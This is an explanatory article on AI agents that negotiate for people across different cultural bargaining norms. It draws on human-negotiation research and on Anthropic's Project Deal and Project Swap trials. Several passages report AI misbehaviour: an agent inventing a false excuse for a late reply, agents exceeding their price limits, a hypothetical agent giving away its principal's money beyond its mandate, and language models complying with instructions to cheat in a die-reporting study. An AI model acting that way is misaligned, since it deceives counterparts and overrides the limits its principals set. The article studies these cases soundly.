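# AI agents that negotiate for people with different cultural bargaining norms

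## Bargaining through an AI agent, and how bargaining norms differ

An AI negotiating agent is a computer system that bargains on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. The other side, which may be a person or another agent, is the counterpart. Most such agents now run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to read and write ordinary messages, so they can haggle in words much as a human buyer would by email. The principal and counterpart may come from places with different customs about how to refuse, when a promise binds and what counts as a fair split. One message can then mean different things to the two sides, a difficulty that human traders also face.

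In *Culture and Negotiation*, a review of research on human negotiators, Brett and Crotty (2007) define negotiation as a process by which people with conflicting interests decide how to allocate resources or work together. The legal scholar Eidenmüller (2024) argues in *Game Over* that a definition limited to people no longer quite fits, because AI can now assist or even replace human negotiators. The interests still belong to people, though, and an agent may act on them only within its mandate, which is what the person it represents has authorised it to seek, offer, reveal and agree to.

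A mandate can be simple. Walmart's customers will be able to approve every purchase that an AI agent proposes, or let the agent buy alone up to a spending limit, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). That is enough for shopping, but a haggling agent must also know which concessions its principal would make, and in exchange for what. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has explored having the user supply a signed document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It is also weighing how often an agent should check back with its user during a negotiation, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times.

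### Where agents already negotiate

Large companies were early users of AI agents for bargaining, and they began with their small suppliers. About a fifth of Walmart's more than 100,000 suppliers had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues explain in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* that hiring enough human buyers to bargain with these suppliers would have cost more than it brought in. Walmart gave the job to a chatbot, which works within preset limits on what the company will concede over payment, termination and business expansion. After a pilot, Walmart extended the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa, where the chatbot reached deals with 68% of participating suppliers and saved 3% on average, according to ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*. These figures combine the three countries, so they don't show whether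 suppliers in Chile bargained differently from suppliers in South Africa.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) names the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone as users too. These firms differ in how much they let AI decide. Revilla and Saenz (2025) write in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* that Walmart lets AI settle replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. At Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement. Vodafone has used a semi-autonomous system for maintenance and operations contracts, in which the AI can act within set limits while people make the critical decisions.

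Pactum says it has more than 50 large companies as customers, including Walmart. Its software translates every negotiation automatically and lets buyers set different limits for different regions, according to its product page *Capture savings*. This mostly removes the language barrier for their suppliers, but a translation may not convey how firm an offer is or what the supplier hoped the buyer would infer from it.

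### One price, or several issues

In an invented example, a buyer wants 1,000 cups. Each cup is worth $12.00 to the buyer if it arrives in four weeks and $11.50 if it arrives in eight. Each cup costs the seller $8.00 to supply in four weeks and $6.50 in eight, because the longer schedule lets the seller avoid overtime and rushed freight. Neither side has anyone else to trade with.

If delivery is fixed at four weeks, the buyer comes out ahead at any price below $12.00 and the seller at any price above $8.00. These limits are their reservation prices, the worst prices each would accept rather than make no deal. The range between them is the bargaining zone. Reservation prices depend on what else is available. If another workshop offered the same cups in four weeks at $11.00, the buyer would refuse to pay this seller more than that, and the zone would shrink to $8.00–$11.00.

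Suppose the two agree on $10.00. The buyer gains $2.00 a cup and so does the seller, which makes $4,000 for the whole order. At $11.00 the buyer gains $1.00 and the seller $3.00, and the total is still $4,000. Write v for the buyer's value, c for the seller's cost and p for the price, and the reason is plain:

(v − p) + (p − c) = v − c

The price drops out. What remains, multiplied by the number of cups, is the joint gain: the total benefit that a deal creates for both sides compared with no deal. Haggling over price alone can only divide that total or destroy it. It destroys it when the talks reach an impasse, which is a negotiation that ends without a deal. (An impasse is sometimes the right result. If the cups cost the seller $13.00 each there would be no zone, and both sides should walk away.)

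Now let the delivery date move as well.

| Delivery | Worth to buyer, per cup | Cost to seller, per cup | Bargaining zone | Joint gain on 1,000 cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | $12.00 | $8.00 | $8.00 to $12.00 | $4,000 |
| Eight weeks | $11.50 | $6.50 | $6.50 to $11.50 | $5,000 |

Waiting costs the buyer 50 cents a cup and saves the seller $1.50, so late delivery is worth a dollar a cup more to the pair. The seller has to lower the price to give the buyer a reason to accept the delay. Going from four weeks at $10.00 to eight weeks at $9.00 raises each side's gain from $2,000 to $2,500. The standard name for trading concessions across issues in this way is log-rolling. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), who ran a large competition between AI negotiators, use the term in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. Researchers call bargaining over a single price distributive, and bargaining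 in which trades can increase the total gain integrative.

But neither side can see the other's row of numbers. The buyer knows that waiting costs it 50 cents, but not that waiting saves the seller three times as much. Telling the other side is risky, because a seller who admits that a late cup costs only $6.50 may get an offer of $6.60. The two still have to share enough information to find the better date, and people in different places have learned different ways of sharing it.

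### Four kinds of norm

A bargaining norm is a group's shared expectation about how people should bargain. The norms that matter most for an agent concern directness, commitment, politeness and fairness. In Brett and Crotty's review, the clearest contrasts are between negotiators from the United States and those from Japan, Hong Kong or China.

**Directness.** US negotiators mostly learned each other's priorities by asking and answering questions. Japanese negotiators relied more on indirect communication, which conveys a preference through hints, context or patterns of offers. They inferred the other side's priorities from the sequence of proposals and counterproposals. Adair and Brett later found a similar split in a larger set of transcripts. The 102 pairs from Russia, Japan, Hong Kong and Thailand communicated more indirectly, and the 89 pairs from Germany, Israel, Sweden and the United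 States more directly.

In the cup example, a direct buyer asks whether eight weeks would save the seller money. An indirect seller might offer four weeks at $10.50 and then, without comment, eight weeks at $9.00. Both offers leave the seller $2.50 a cup. A buyer used to reading offers sees that the price drop of $1.50 is more than the 50 cents that waiting would cost, and takes the later date. This method can fail because the buyer has to guess that the seller likes both offers about equally. Still, in these studies, negotiators who gathered information well in their own group's way reached equally high joint gains.

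Negotiators may differ in how much an early offer commits them. Adair, Weingart and Brett compared 20 Japanese pairs with 20 US pairs and found that early offers served to gather information in the Japanese negotiations, while in the US ones they consolidated information the negotiators already had. So a seller who opens at $10.50 may be trying to learn what the buyer wants or may be stating roughly what the final price should be. If the seller later asks $10.80 for the same cups, one buyer will take it as further exploration and another as a broken promise. That inference about buyers' reactions goes beyond the data, since the researchers coded what early offers did in the conversation and did not ask whether anyone felt bound by them.

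**Politeness.** How much courtesy a group expects depends partly on how much it cares about face, the public standing that a person claims and that others can respect or damage. Liu, Friedman and Chi studied distributive bargaining and found that concern for face, a preference for harmony and *ren qing* (a belief in the importance of long-term relationships) affected how well Chinese negotiators did, but not how well US negotiators did. A flat "your price is far too high" could therefore offend some sellers and seem routine to others, though the study did not test particular sentences.

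**Fairness.** Tinsley and Pillutla gave US and Hong Kong negotiators the same instruction to cooperate. The US participants took it to mean striving for joint gain, and the Hong Kong participants took it to mean aiming for equality. Suppose the buyer and seller of the cups are choosing between two deals. Eight weeks at $8.00 gives the buyer $3,500 and the seller $1,500, while four weeks at $10.00 gives each of them $2,000. A negotiator seeking joint gain would pick the first and one seeking equality the second, and both could honestly say that they cooperated. Eight weeks at $9.00 would satisfy both principles, if the two sides kept talking long enough to find it. A principal who tells an agent only to "be cooperative" hasn't specified which of these goals it should pursue.

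Nationality alone does not show how a person will bargain. Brett and Crotty use "culture" to mean the central tendency of a group, and they report that the cultural values researchers measure in individuals do not predict behaviour very well. They give the example of China, where public-sector managers may be quite collectivist, while those who chose private multinational firms probably are not, at least in the sense of putting the public good above the firm's. Circumstances also matter. Gelfand and Realo found that making negotiators answerable to others for their behaviour pushed people with individualist values towards competition and people with collectivist values towards cooperation.

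Some of these studies have small samples, the review dates from 2007, and Brett and Crotty concede that studies comparing whole groups do not directly test why the groups differ. An agent's designer can use this work to list things that two sides may understand differently, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting what a particular seller will do.

### What changes when an agent does the bargaining

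Human representatives also bring cultural habits to a negotiation, but the people who send them usually know those habits. A language model learns how to ask, concede and refuse from its training, and its habits may match neither the principal's customs nor the counterpart's. Instructions may not override them. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), an experiment in which agents traded books for the company's employees, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The experiment did not examine cultural norms, but it gives reason to doubt that an instruction such as "be patient and polite" will substantially change how an agent negotiates.

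The principal may also never learn that anything went wrong. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a trial market where agents closed sales without consulting anyone. People whose agents ran on a weaker model got worse deals and did not notice.

In the earlier example, the seller offers delivery in four weeks at $10.50 and then in eight weeks at $9.00. Suppose the buyer's agent expects people to say outright what they want. It treats the second offer as a change of subject, keeps pressing on the four-week price and closes at $10.00. The buyer is pleased to receive an order confirmation for cups on the early date at $2.00 below its limit, but the buyer and seller together have lost $1,000. A person approving the final agreement, as under Maersk's rule, might well miss the mistake, because nothing looks wrong with the agreement and the buyer never saw the offer that the agent misread several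 messages earlier.

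## How value is lost when human negotiators follow different norms

Experiments with people can measure how much value a missed trade loses, because the researchers set the payoffs. Each participant gets a private sheet that lists what every possible term is worth to them in points. After each pair bargains, the researchers add up both sides' points and compare the total with other pairs' totals.

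Brett and Okumura (1998), in *Inter and Intra-Cultural Negotiation*, used this method to test whether people from different countries earn less together. They collected 95 simulated negotiations: 30 between a Japanese and a US negotiator, 47 between two US negotiators and 18 between two Japanese negotiators. As they predicted, the mixed pairs reached lower joint gains than either kind of same-culture pair. This suggests that something goes wrong in the meeting itself. If one nationality were just better at the exercise, the mixed pairs would probably have landed about halfway between the other two groups.

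People in the mixed pairs understood less about each other's priorities and about the value of a compatible issue, which is one where both sides want the same thing. Suppose the buyer and seller of the cups both prefer plain cartons, but each assumes that the other wants gift boxes. They might compromise on half and half, which would leave both worse off. The mixed pairs were also less able to turn information about priorities into joint gains when it was available.

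### Missing a hint, and hearing it without using it

In the cup example, poor understanding and poor use of information can cost the same amount. The buyer's agent missed the seller's hint about late delivery and agreed to four weeks at $10.00, which cost the buyer and seller $1,000, a fifth of the joint gain they could have had.

Now suppose the buyer asks directly whether the date matters, and the seller replies that later would be convenient. The buyer now knows the seller's priority. But it prefers four weeks itself, so it settles the date first, then negotiates the price and again closes on $10.00. The pair still loses the same $1,000. To use what it learned, the buyer has to put date and price into one offer. Eight weeks at any price between $8.50 and $9.50 would leave both sides better off than the deal they made.

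So an agent can summarise the other side's priorities correctly and still fail. It also has to make offers that follow from them.

### What the negotiators said to each other

Adair, Okumura and Brett (2001), in *Negotiation behavior when cultures collide*, looked for the cause by having Japanese and US managers bargain over several issues, in same-culture and mixed pairs, and coding transcripts of what each person said. The US managers exchanged information directly in both settings and avoided trying to persuade or apply pressure. The Japanese managers relied more on indirect exchange among themselves, but moved towards the direct American style in mixed pairs.

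Joint gains in the mixed pairs were still lower. This suggests that an agent may need to do more than copy the other side's manner, because one side here had already done much of that. Brett and Crotty report that the researchers suggested the adaptation had not really worked. The US negotiators did not understand the Japanese negotiators' priorities, and they tried and failed to get their counterparts to discuss how the negotiation should proceed.

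Later transcripts help to explain this. Adair and Brett's 2005 study compared direct and indirect groups and also included 45 mixed pairs, from either the United States and Hong Kong or the United States and Japan. The mixed pairs asked and answered questions much as direct negotiators do, but they seemed unable to turn the answers into offers, and their joint gains lagged. Brett and Crotty think the two sides use offers for different purposes. Indirect negotiators make offers throughout the first three quarters of the talks to learn, while direct negotiators ask questions first and catch up on offers only in the last quarter. An indirect negotiator in a mixed pair that adopts the direct style may therefore lose a familiar way of getting information.

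In Adair, Weingart and Brett's transcripts, early offers were associated with higher joint gains for Japanese pairs and lower joint gains for American pairs. Exchanging information before the first offer showed the reverse pattern. The researchers had expected early offers to anchor the US talks by keeping later discussion near the first number. If timing caused the difference, a fixed rule such as "always ask before you offer" would have suited the American pairs and hurt the Japanese pairs. But these are patterns in how pairs happened to bargain, so timing may not have been the cause.

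*Advances in methods and theory for research in international business negotiations* (Graham, 2020) describes a recorded negotiation that went wrong quickly. An American seller opened with persuasive appeals. The Japanese buyer asked him to describe his situation first, but the seller ignored the request and kept pressing. Both men later reported discomfort and said they had bargained in their own interest. Each rated the other, but not himself, as very exploitative, and their joint profit was below average. Graham's team chose this moment because it looked like a misunderstanding, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

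In another study that Graham describes, 176 executive MBA students from Hong Kong and the United States bargained in teams and then reviewed the video. Both groups blamed the other side's refusal to move for roughly 40% of the tense moments. The Americans also blamed a disregard for normal negotiating procedure for 12% of their tense moments, compared with 5% for the Chinese. People seldom notice their own procedure until someone departs from it, and the departure can then look like bad faith.

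### Is directness simply better?

Earlier research had found that when both negotiators were American, sharing information about priorities and avoiding displays of power raised joint gains. In *Culture and Joint Gains in Negotiation*, Brett, Adair and colleagues (1998) studied negotiators from France, Russia, Japan, Hong Kong, Brazil and the United States to learn whether people elsewhere used the same strategies and how well they did. If direct negotiators did better everywhere, an AI agent could ask everyone plain questions and ignore other bargaining norms.

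*Culture and negotiation strategy* (Adair, Brett and colleagues, 2004) re-examined six cultures the team had studied before. Of the five cultural values and norms measured, only norms about sharing information were directly related to joint gains. The cultures with the highest joint gains shared information directly, or combined direct with indirect sharing. Power tactics could help or hurt, depending on local norms and on whether the negotiators also exchanged enough information. These findings give some support to asking plain questions, but they also suggest that an agent that can only ask and answer questions will miss part of what a successful negotiator is saying if that person's culture mixes direct and indirect sharing. Both negotiators in each pair came from the same culture, so the study can't show what happens when two of these styles meet.

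Graham and his collaborators did much broader research with one standard exercise, which more than 1,200 businesspeople from 22 cultural groups have now completed. The exercise has the same structure as the cup problem. A buyer and a seller set prices for three products. The buyer has most to gain on one product, the seller has most to gain on another, and the third is worth the same to both. Each earns 40 points if they meet in the middle on every price, but 52 if each gives way on the product that matters more to the other and they meet in the middle on the third.

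Graham, Mahdavi and Fatehi-Rad (2020), in *Finding Potential Speed Bumps and Pitfalls in Buyer–Seller Negotiations in Twenty Cultures*, analysed 1,198 of these negotiators. The Japanese earned the most, at 47.9 points each, and the Germans the least, at 40.9, barely more than they would have got by settling at the midpoint throughout. In 15 of the groups, the researchers also transcribed what six negotiators said and sorted their statements into 11 types, such as questions, promises and threats. The mix of types was surprisingly similar across groups, with an average correlation of 0.935 between pairs of groups, where 1 would mean identical proportions. A correlation that high is fairly easy to reach, though, because giving and asking for information made up more than half of the statements in every group except the Iranian one. The groups could still differ considerably in how often they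 used the rarer types.

Speaking style varied much more. In half an hour the Brazilians said "no" about 42 times on average, the Americans between four and five times and the Japanese about twice. The Iranians talked over each other 47 times and the Americans five. An agent that bargains in writing will still encounter the word "no", though not interruptions or silences. A counterpart who says "no" twice in a negotiation probably means something stronger by it than one who says it every minute.

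Groups that asked more questions reported more satisfaction and more cooperative bargaining, but the link with profit was weaker. The Germans and Iranians asked the fewest questions and earned the least, but the British asked fairly few and earned 47.2 points, while the Mexicans asked many and earned 43.1. With only 15 groups and six people recorded in each, these comparisons are better for suggesting where trouble might arise than for predicting it. Graham and colleagues also advise caution and warn that their figures could feed stereotypes. The public dataset, Graham's *Negotiation Behaviors in 22 Cultures*, contains only group averages, so it doesn't show how much individuals within a group differ.

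### Mixed pairs that did not fall behind

Comparing same-culture pairs can't show whether mixing cultures causes a loss, and the results of experiments that did mix them are less consistent than later summaries suggest. In *The culturally intelligent negotiator*, Imai and Gelfand (2010) write that researchers have consistently found lower joint profit when negotiators come from different cultures. They cite Adler and Graham's *Cross-cultural Interaction* (1989), which used the three-product exercise with 462 experienced businesspeople. Its 30 US–Japanese pairs averaged 91.7 joint points, less than the Japanese pairs (95.9) but slightly more than the US pairs (89.1).

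Japanese negotiators individually earned 47.9 points with each other and 43.5 with Americans. Americans earned 44.9 with each other and 48.2 with Japanese partners, although that rise was not statistically significant. The Americans were also more satisfied after the mixed negotiations. An agent could represent either side in such a negotiation, and the joint total alone would not show which side had lost points because of the mismatch.

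Adler and Graham also compared English-speaking and French-speaking Canadians. English speakers averaged 28 minutes and 86.5 points when they bargained with French speakers, compared with 18 minutes and 90.5 points among themselves. French-speaking pairs scored 86.6 among themselves, so mixing made no difference to their scores. Across all four groups and six measures, the researchers found a significant change between same-culture and mixed negotiations in 7 of 24 comparisons, and some of those changes were improvements.

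Natlandsmyr and Rognes found something similar with Mexican and Norwegian negotiators in *Culture, Behavior, and Negotiation Outcomes* (1995). The Norwegian pairs reached better joint outcomes than the Mexican pairs, and the mixed pairs, of which there were only six, did about as well as the Mexican pairs. According to Brett and Crotty, the transcripts suggest a reason. Norwegians haggled first, then looked for trades, then made final adjustments, whereas Mexicans kept haggling to the end. A Norwegian who waits for a Mexican counterpart to stop haggling before proposing a trade might therefore never propose one.

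| Study | Mixed pairs | Joint gain of the mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Brett and Okumura | 30 US–Japanese | Below both US and Japanese pairs |
| Adler and Graham | 30 US–Japanese | Between US and Japanese pairs |
| Adler and Graham | 26 English- and French-speaking Canadian | Level with French-speaking pairs, below English-speaking pairs |
| *Culture, Behavior, and Negotiation Outcomes* | 6 Mexican–Norwegian | Level with Mexican pairs, below Norwegian pairs |

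In three of these four comparisons, mixed pairs did about as well as pairs from the weaker group, or better. Having one weaker negotiator in each mixed pair could explain this without any clash of norms. The evidence that different norms themselves destroy value comes mainly from Brett and Okumura's study and the transcript studies that followed it, all of which Brett worked on. The exercise may also matter, because trading offers on three prices could reveal the other side's priorities even to pairs that communicate poorly. The Japanese participants in Los Angeles may also have known American habits well.

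### What else changes in a mixed pair

Missed signals are only one of several things that change when negotiators come from two different countries. Brett and Okumura found that Japanese participants did not treat a good alternative deal as a source of power the way US participants did. The Americans also showed stronger self-interest. Brett and Crotty note that such a mismatch in goals could have led pairs to stop before they found the better deal.

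Language may also be a cause. In Adler and Graham, all the US–Japanese negotiations and the recorded Canadian ones took place in English, so usually someone in each pair was working in a second language. This was true even though the Canadian negotiations were held in Montreal and many of the English speakers were bilingual. People also tend to cooperate less with outsiders, and the anxiety that often comes with meeting foreigners can make thinking less flexible, as Imai and Gelfand point out.

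Good translation could remove much of the language handicap for AI agents, and they should not get nervous when negotiating with foreigners, though they could still miss hints. Agents may therefore lose less value than human negotiators do, but we can't tell from these experiments how much less.

Imai and Gelfand studied which mixed pairs do better by pairing 75 Americans with 75 East Asians who had lived in the United States for less than five years. One person in each pair played a wine merchant and the other a grocer, and they had 20 minutes to agree on five issues about a shared shop. At least a week earlier, everyone had filled in a questionnaire on cultural intelligence, the ability to adapt to culturally unfamiliar situations. Pairs with higher scores more often responded to each other's information with useful information of their own, and pairs that did this earned more together.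 General cognitive ability, emotional intelligence, personality and time spent abroad did not predict these exchanges.

The pair's profits depended more on the cultural intelligence of the lower-scoring member than on that of the higher-scoring one. A skilled negotiator could not easily make up for a partner who did not reciprocate, so this should lower expectations of what a well-built agent can achieve alone. But the researchers measured cultural intelligence and did not train anyone in it, so they can't say that raising it would raise profits.

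### How far these experiments reach

The participants in these studies were all playing roles. They read on a sheet how many points late delivery was worth, while a real seller may have to work out its value, perhaps during the talks. Nobody in a one-hour exercise has to deal with the same supplier next year, which probably matters most for groups that care about long relationships. The choice of participants may also matter. Adler and Graham used only people with business experience because earlier research had found that students bargain differently, but Imai and Gelfand's participants were students.

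Much of the evidence is also old, and some publications share the same data. Baber notes in *Looking inside Japanese-Japanese Intracultural Business Negotiation* that research published in 2007 used the same late-1990s data as earlier work by Adair, Okumura and Brett. He adds that academics still often cite a 1988 book on Japanese negotiators that contains three anecdotes and no data. Graham and colleagues collected their data over 36 years and see little sign that the passage of time affected it, but they acknowledge that researchers in this field rarely repeat each other's studies.

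Nationality is also only a rough guide to a negotiator's bargaining norms. Graham and colleagues found that negotiators in Tianjin averaged 12.4 on a 15-point scale of cooperative bargaining, compared with 10.7 in Guangzhou and 9.6 in the United States. The two Chinese cities differed more from each other than Guangzhou did from the United States.

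## Taking instructions from the principal

People who send a colleague to bargain for them can leave a lot unsaid, because the colleague usually knows which remarks would embarrass the firm, whether a quoted price is final and how much an old customer matters. An AI agent doesn't start with this knowledge and can't reliably infer it from nationality, so the principal has to include it in the instructions.

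### A mandate for the cup seller

For the seller in the earlier example, a mandate might look like this:

| Part | The seller's instruction |
|---|---|
| Limits | For 1,000 cups, never accept less than $8.00 each for delivery in four weeks, or $6.50 in eight. |
| Priorities | The later date saves us $1.50 a cup. Eight weeks at $9.00 is as good for us as four weeks at $10.50. |
| Relationship | Give up as much as 40 cents a cup to end on good terms, but stay within the limits. |
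| Conduct | Never invent another buyer or a deadline. Never raise a price we have quoted for the same order. When you refuse, give a reason and offer something else. |
| Disclosure | You may say that a later date suits us and that we would charge less for it. Keep our costs and the size of the saving private. |
| Coming back | Ask me before accepting less than $8.60 for four weeks or $7.10 for eight, or any term not covered here. Also ask if you can't tell whether the buyer has agreed, refused or taken offence. |

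With only two dates, the agent could work out the seller's priorities from the price limits. A real contract may also cover packaging, payment, returns and exclusivity, and nobody writes a separate price limit for every combination, so the seller has to state what each change is worth.

Putting a price on goodwill may seem crude, but "look after the relationship" could justify a concession of five cents a cup or of two dollars. The seller's 40 cents comes from a rough estimate. Suppose a repeat order would earn $2,000, and parting on good terms would raise the chance of getting it from 40% to 60%. Goodwill is then worth

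(0.60 − 0.40) × $2,000 = $400

which is 40 cents on each of the 1,000 cups. A seller who dislikes this sort of sum can compare deals instead. Would she rather get $9.00 from an irritated buyer or $8.70 from a contented one? A few such answers would give the agent much the same information.

The rules on conduct matter because the final price doesn't show how the agent got it. An agent that reaches $11.00 by inventing a rival buyer has respected every limit, but may have shamed the seller in front of people she meets every year. Principals will probably leave out many of these rules because nobody at home needs to be told them. For example, a principal may not mention the rule about quoted prices, though not everyone treats an early offer as binding.

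On disclosure, the seller lets the agent reveal which date she prefers but not by how much. That is enough for the buyer to start looking for a better deal, without showing how low she could go. The prices at which the agent must ask sit 60 cents above the limits, so that she can decide for herself whether a thin margin is worth the work. (Agents sometimes exceed their limits anyway, so it is safer to enforce the limits in ordinary software as well.)

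A careful agent should be able to fill some gaps in its instructions. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, Claude should respect standards that a person might not think to mention, and ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But ambiguity is easy to miss when one reading seems obvious. The US and Hong Kong negotiators who understood "cooperate" differently had no reason to ask what it meant, and a model that has learned one of those meanings may also fail to ask.

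### Project Deal: bargaining after a ten-minute interview

The agents in Project Deal worked from much less detailed instructions. In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers became the agents' instructions, and each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

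Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, only one of which was real. In the real market and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the remaining two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

In these mixed markets, people with Opus agents closed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are large differences given the median price of $12.00. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

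The people who got worse deals did not seem to notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another. Seventeen of them ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. With so few people, though, the survey could have missed a mild preference for the better deals.

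Participants also differed in how they wanted their agents to bargain. One wrote "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic took the asking prices into account, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid.

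The price a seller gave in the interview therefore seems to have mattered more than the tone she asked for. This conclusion is tentative because participants chose their own instructions, and asking for a high price may be part of what they meant by bargaining hard. Anthropic also acknowledges some tension with a 2025 finding by Imas, Lee and Misra that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform.

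### Asking for a certain manner

A principal may care how an agent negotiates for reasons other than price. One participant in Project Deal wanted his colleagues to think of him as "nice and not a haggler", and figures on prices and sales can't show whether they did.

The agents could follow instructions about style. One employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent played the part throughout its negotiations, tipping its hat and gazing at sunsets. But it is harder to make an agent bargain in a particular way. An agent told to follow the cup seller's customs might apologise gracefully in every message and still raise a price it had quoted the day before. Instructions that describe actions, like the conduct rules in the mandate, are probably safer than adjectives such as "respectful". A model's manner may also shift with the language it writes in, so the seller can't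 assume that a successful trial in one language will carry over to another.

Project Deal can't show whether instructions about manner work across cultures. It compared models and instructions, not people's backgrounds, though some participants may well have grown up with different bargaining norms. The participants were volunteers who worked for one company in one city and knew they would meet to hand over the goods, and Claude bargained for both sides. A low opening offer that does no harm between colleagues' agents could still end talks with a supplier who takes it as an insult.

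Anthropic's later book-trading experiment, Project Swap, covered more people and places than Project Deal, with 201 employees in six offices. The researchers also assigned the instructions themselves, which removes one weakness of the earlier experiment. Colliander (2026) writes in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news report, that half the agents were told to be ruthless and half were told to also see that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Haiku to Opus brought a gain six times as large.

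The agents' limited knowledge of the people they represented held this market back most. Anthropic reports that after a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs. That is about 27 of the 45 possible pairs, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance. In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste very well, but one question about what he already owned would have prevented the purchase.

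Bargaining norms are probably harder to convey in five minutes than a taste in books. According to Colliander, the Project Swap researchers suggest that agents may need to be tested on whether they have understood their client. For the cup seller, the test could be a short list of choices. An agent that understands her should predict that she would take eight weeks at $9.00 over four weeks at $10.20, since the first leaves her $2.50 a cup and the second $2.20. The list should also cover conduct, such as whether she would give up $200 to avoid going back on a quoted price.

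### Loyalty to the principal and duties to the counterpart

An agent that understands the seller perfectly still has to decide how to treat the buyer. In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the other side in a negotiation is a "non-principal". Claude should be honest and considerate to them without representing their interests. It should be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, but it doesn't have to follow their instructions. If the buyer's agent writes "send me your cost sheet", the seller's agent should treat this as information about what the buyer wants and act on the seller's guidance.

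(Anthropic uses "principal" more broadly than a negotiator would. The term also covers Anthropic and any business that builds a product on Claude, and both normally get more trust than the user. A seller who uses a marketplace's agent may therefore be giving instructions alongside the marketplace.)

If the buyer's agent offers $11.80 for cups that the seller would sell for $9.00, the seller's agent may accept, because getting the buyer a good price is the buyer's agent's job. But it must not falsely claim that the cups cost $11.00 to make. Suppose the buyer then mentions that the cups will go in a dishwasher, and the seller's agent knows that the glaze won't survive one. Saying nothing would help close the sale. Some traders would think it shameful to stay silent, and others would expect a buyer to ask, so "be honest and considerate" doesn't by itself settle whether the agent should mention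 the glaze.

Lawyers deal with similar conflicts, and in October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about them. According to Colliander's summary of the report, two people with knowledge of the matter said the company wanted to learn how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. Anthropic declined to comment, and the reports do not include any advice the lawyers gave. The comparison with lawyers is limited because law is a licensed profession whose rules may differ between countries.

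Anthropic is weighing how suspicious an agent should be of other agents, and doesn't want it to become paranoid. Different bargaining norms make the right level of suspicion harder to judge. An agent that ignores a direct question about its priorities may be hiding something, or may expect to reveal them through its offers.

An agent's consideration for others can also leave its principal worse off. According to 凤凰网, some of the more cooperative agents in Project Swap knowingly accepted books their principals had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. That was proper because the agents were following their instructions. But if the cup seller's agent had given away 80 cents a cup out of kindness, it would have been spending her money without permission, since her mandate allows only 40.

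### The principal's customs, or a common floor of honesty

There is a good case for letting the agent follow the principal's customs. The principal will live with the reputation the agent earns. Customs also affect what a sentence means. A high opening offer misleads nobody where everyone opens at twice the price they expect, and "we will think about it" is a clear no where people use it to refuse. A developer who required every agent to state its wishes outright would be imposing one group's manners on everybody else, and the cup seller's agent might sound rude to customers she has known for years.

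But the same customs can mislead an outsider. A buyer unfamiliar with that polite refusal may wait a week for the seller to decide. The counterpart also never agreed to the principal's customs and can't see the agent's instructions. If local custom could justify false statements, a buyer would have little reason to believe anything an unfamiliar agent wrote about stock, quality or delivery dates.

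These arguments can be reconciled in most cases. The principal's customs can govern how much the agent reveals, how it refuses, how high its opening offer is and how warmly it writes. The floor would forbid false statements of fact that the counterpart is likely to rely on, such as an invented rival offer. It would also require the agent to explain a customary phrase once it sees that the counterpart has misunderstood it. Silence about defects would remain disputed, and the floor would need a rule on it.

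Agents need a minimum standard of honesty even when nobody intends to lie. In Project Deal, one Claude agent excused a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic thinks Claude was probably playing the part of a person online. The false excuse did no harm there, but in another negotiation, a supplier might extend a deadline out of sympathy.

### How delegation changes what people ask for

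Another argument for the floor is that people may ask a machine to do things they wouldn't do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game. Participants saw a die roll in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a six every time paid best. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it.

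| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The dial let people profit from a lie without stating it. The figure for the dial is somewhat harsh because the researchers counted anyone who set it even one notch away from full accuracy as partly cheating, but the main findings also held when they used the reported numbers instead of these categories.

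Most people direct a language model with written instructions, and these produced less cheating than the dial. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some dishonesty, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully, even though obeying would have earned them money, while the language models overwhelmingly complied. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so current ones may refuse more often.

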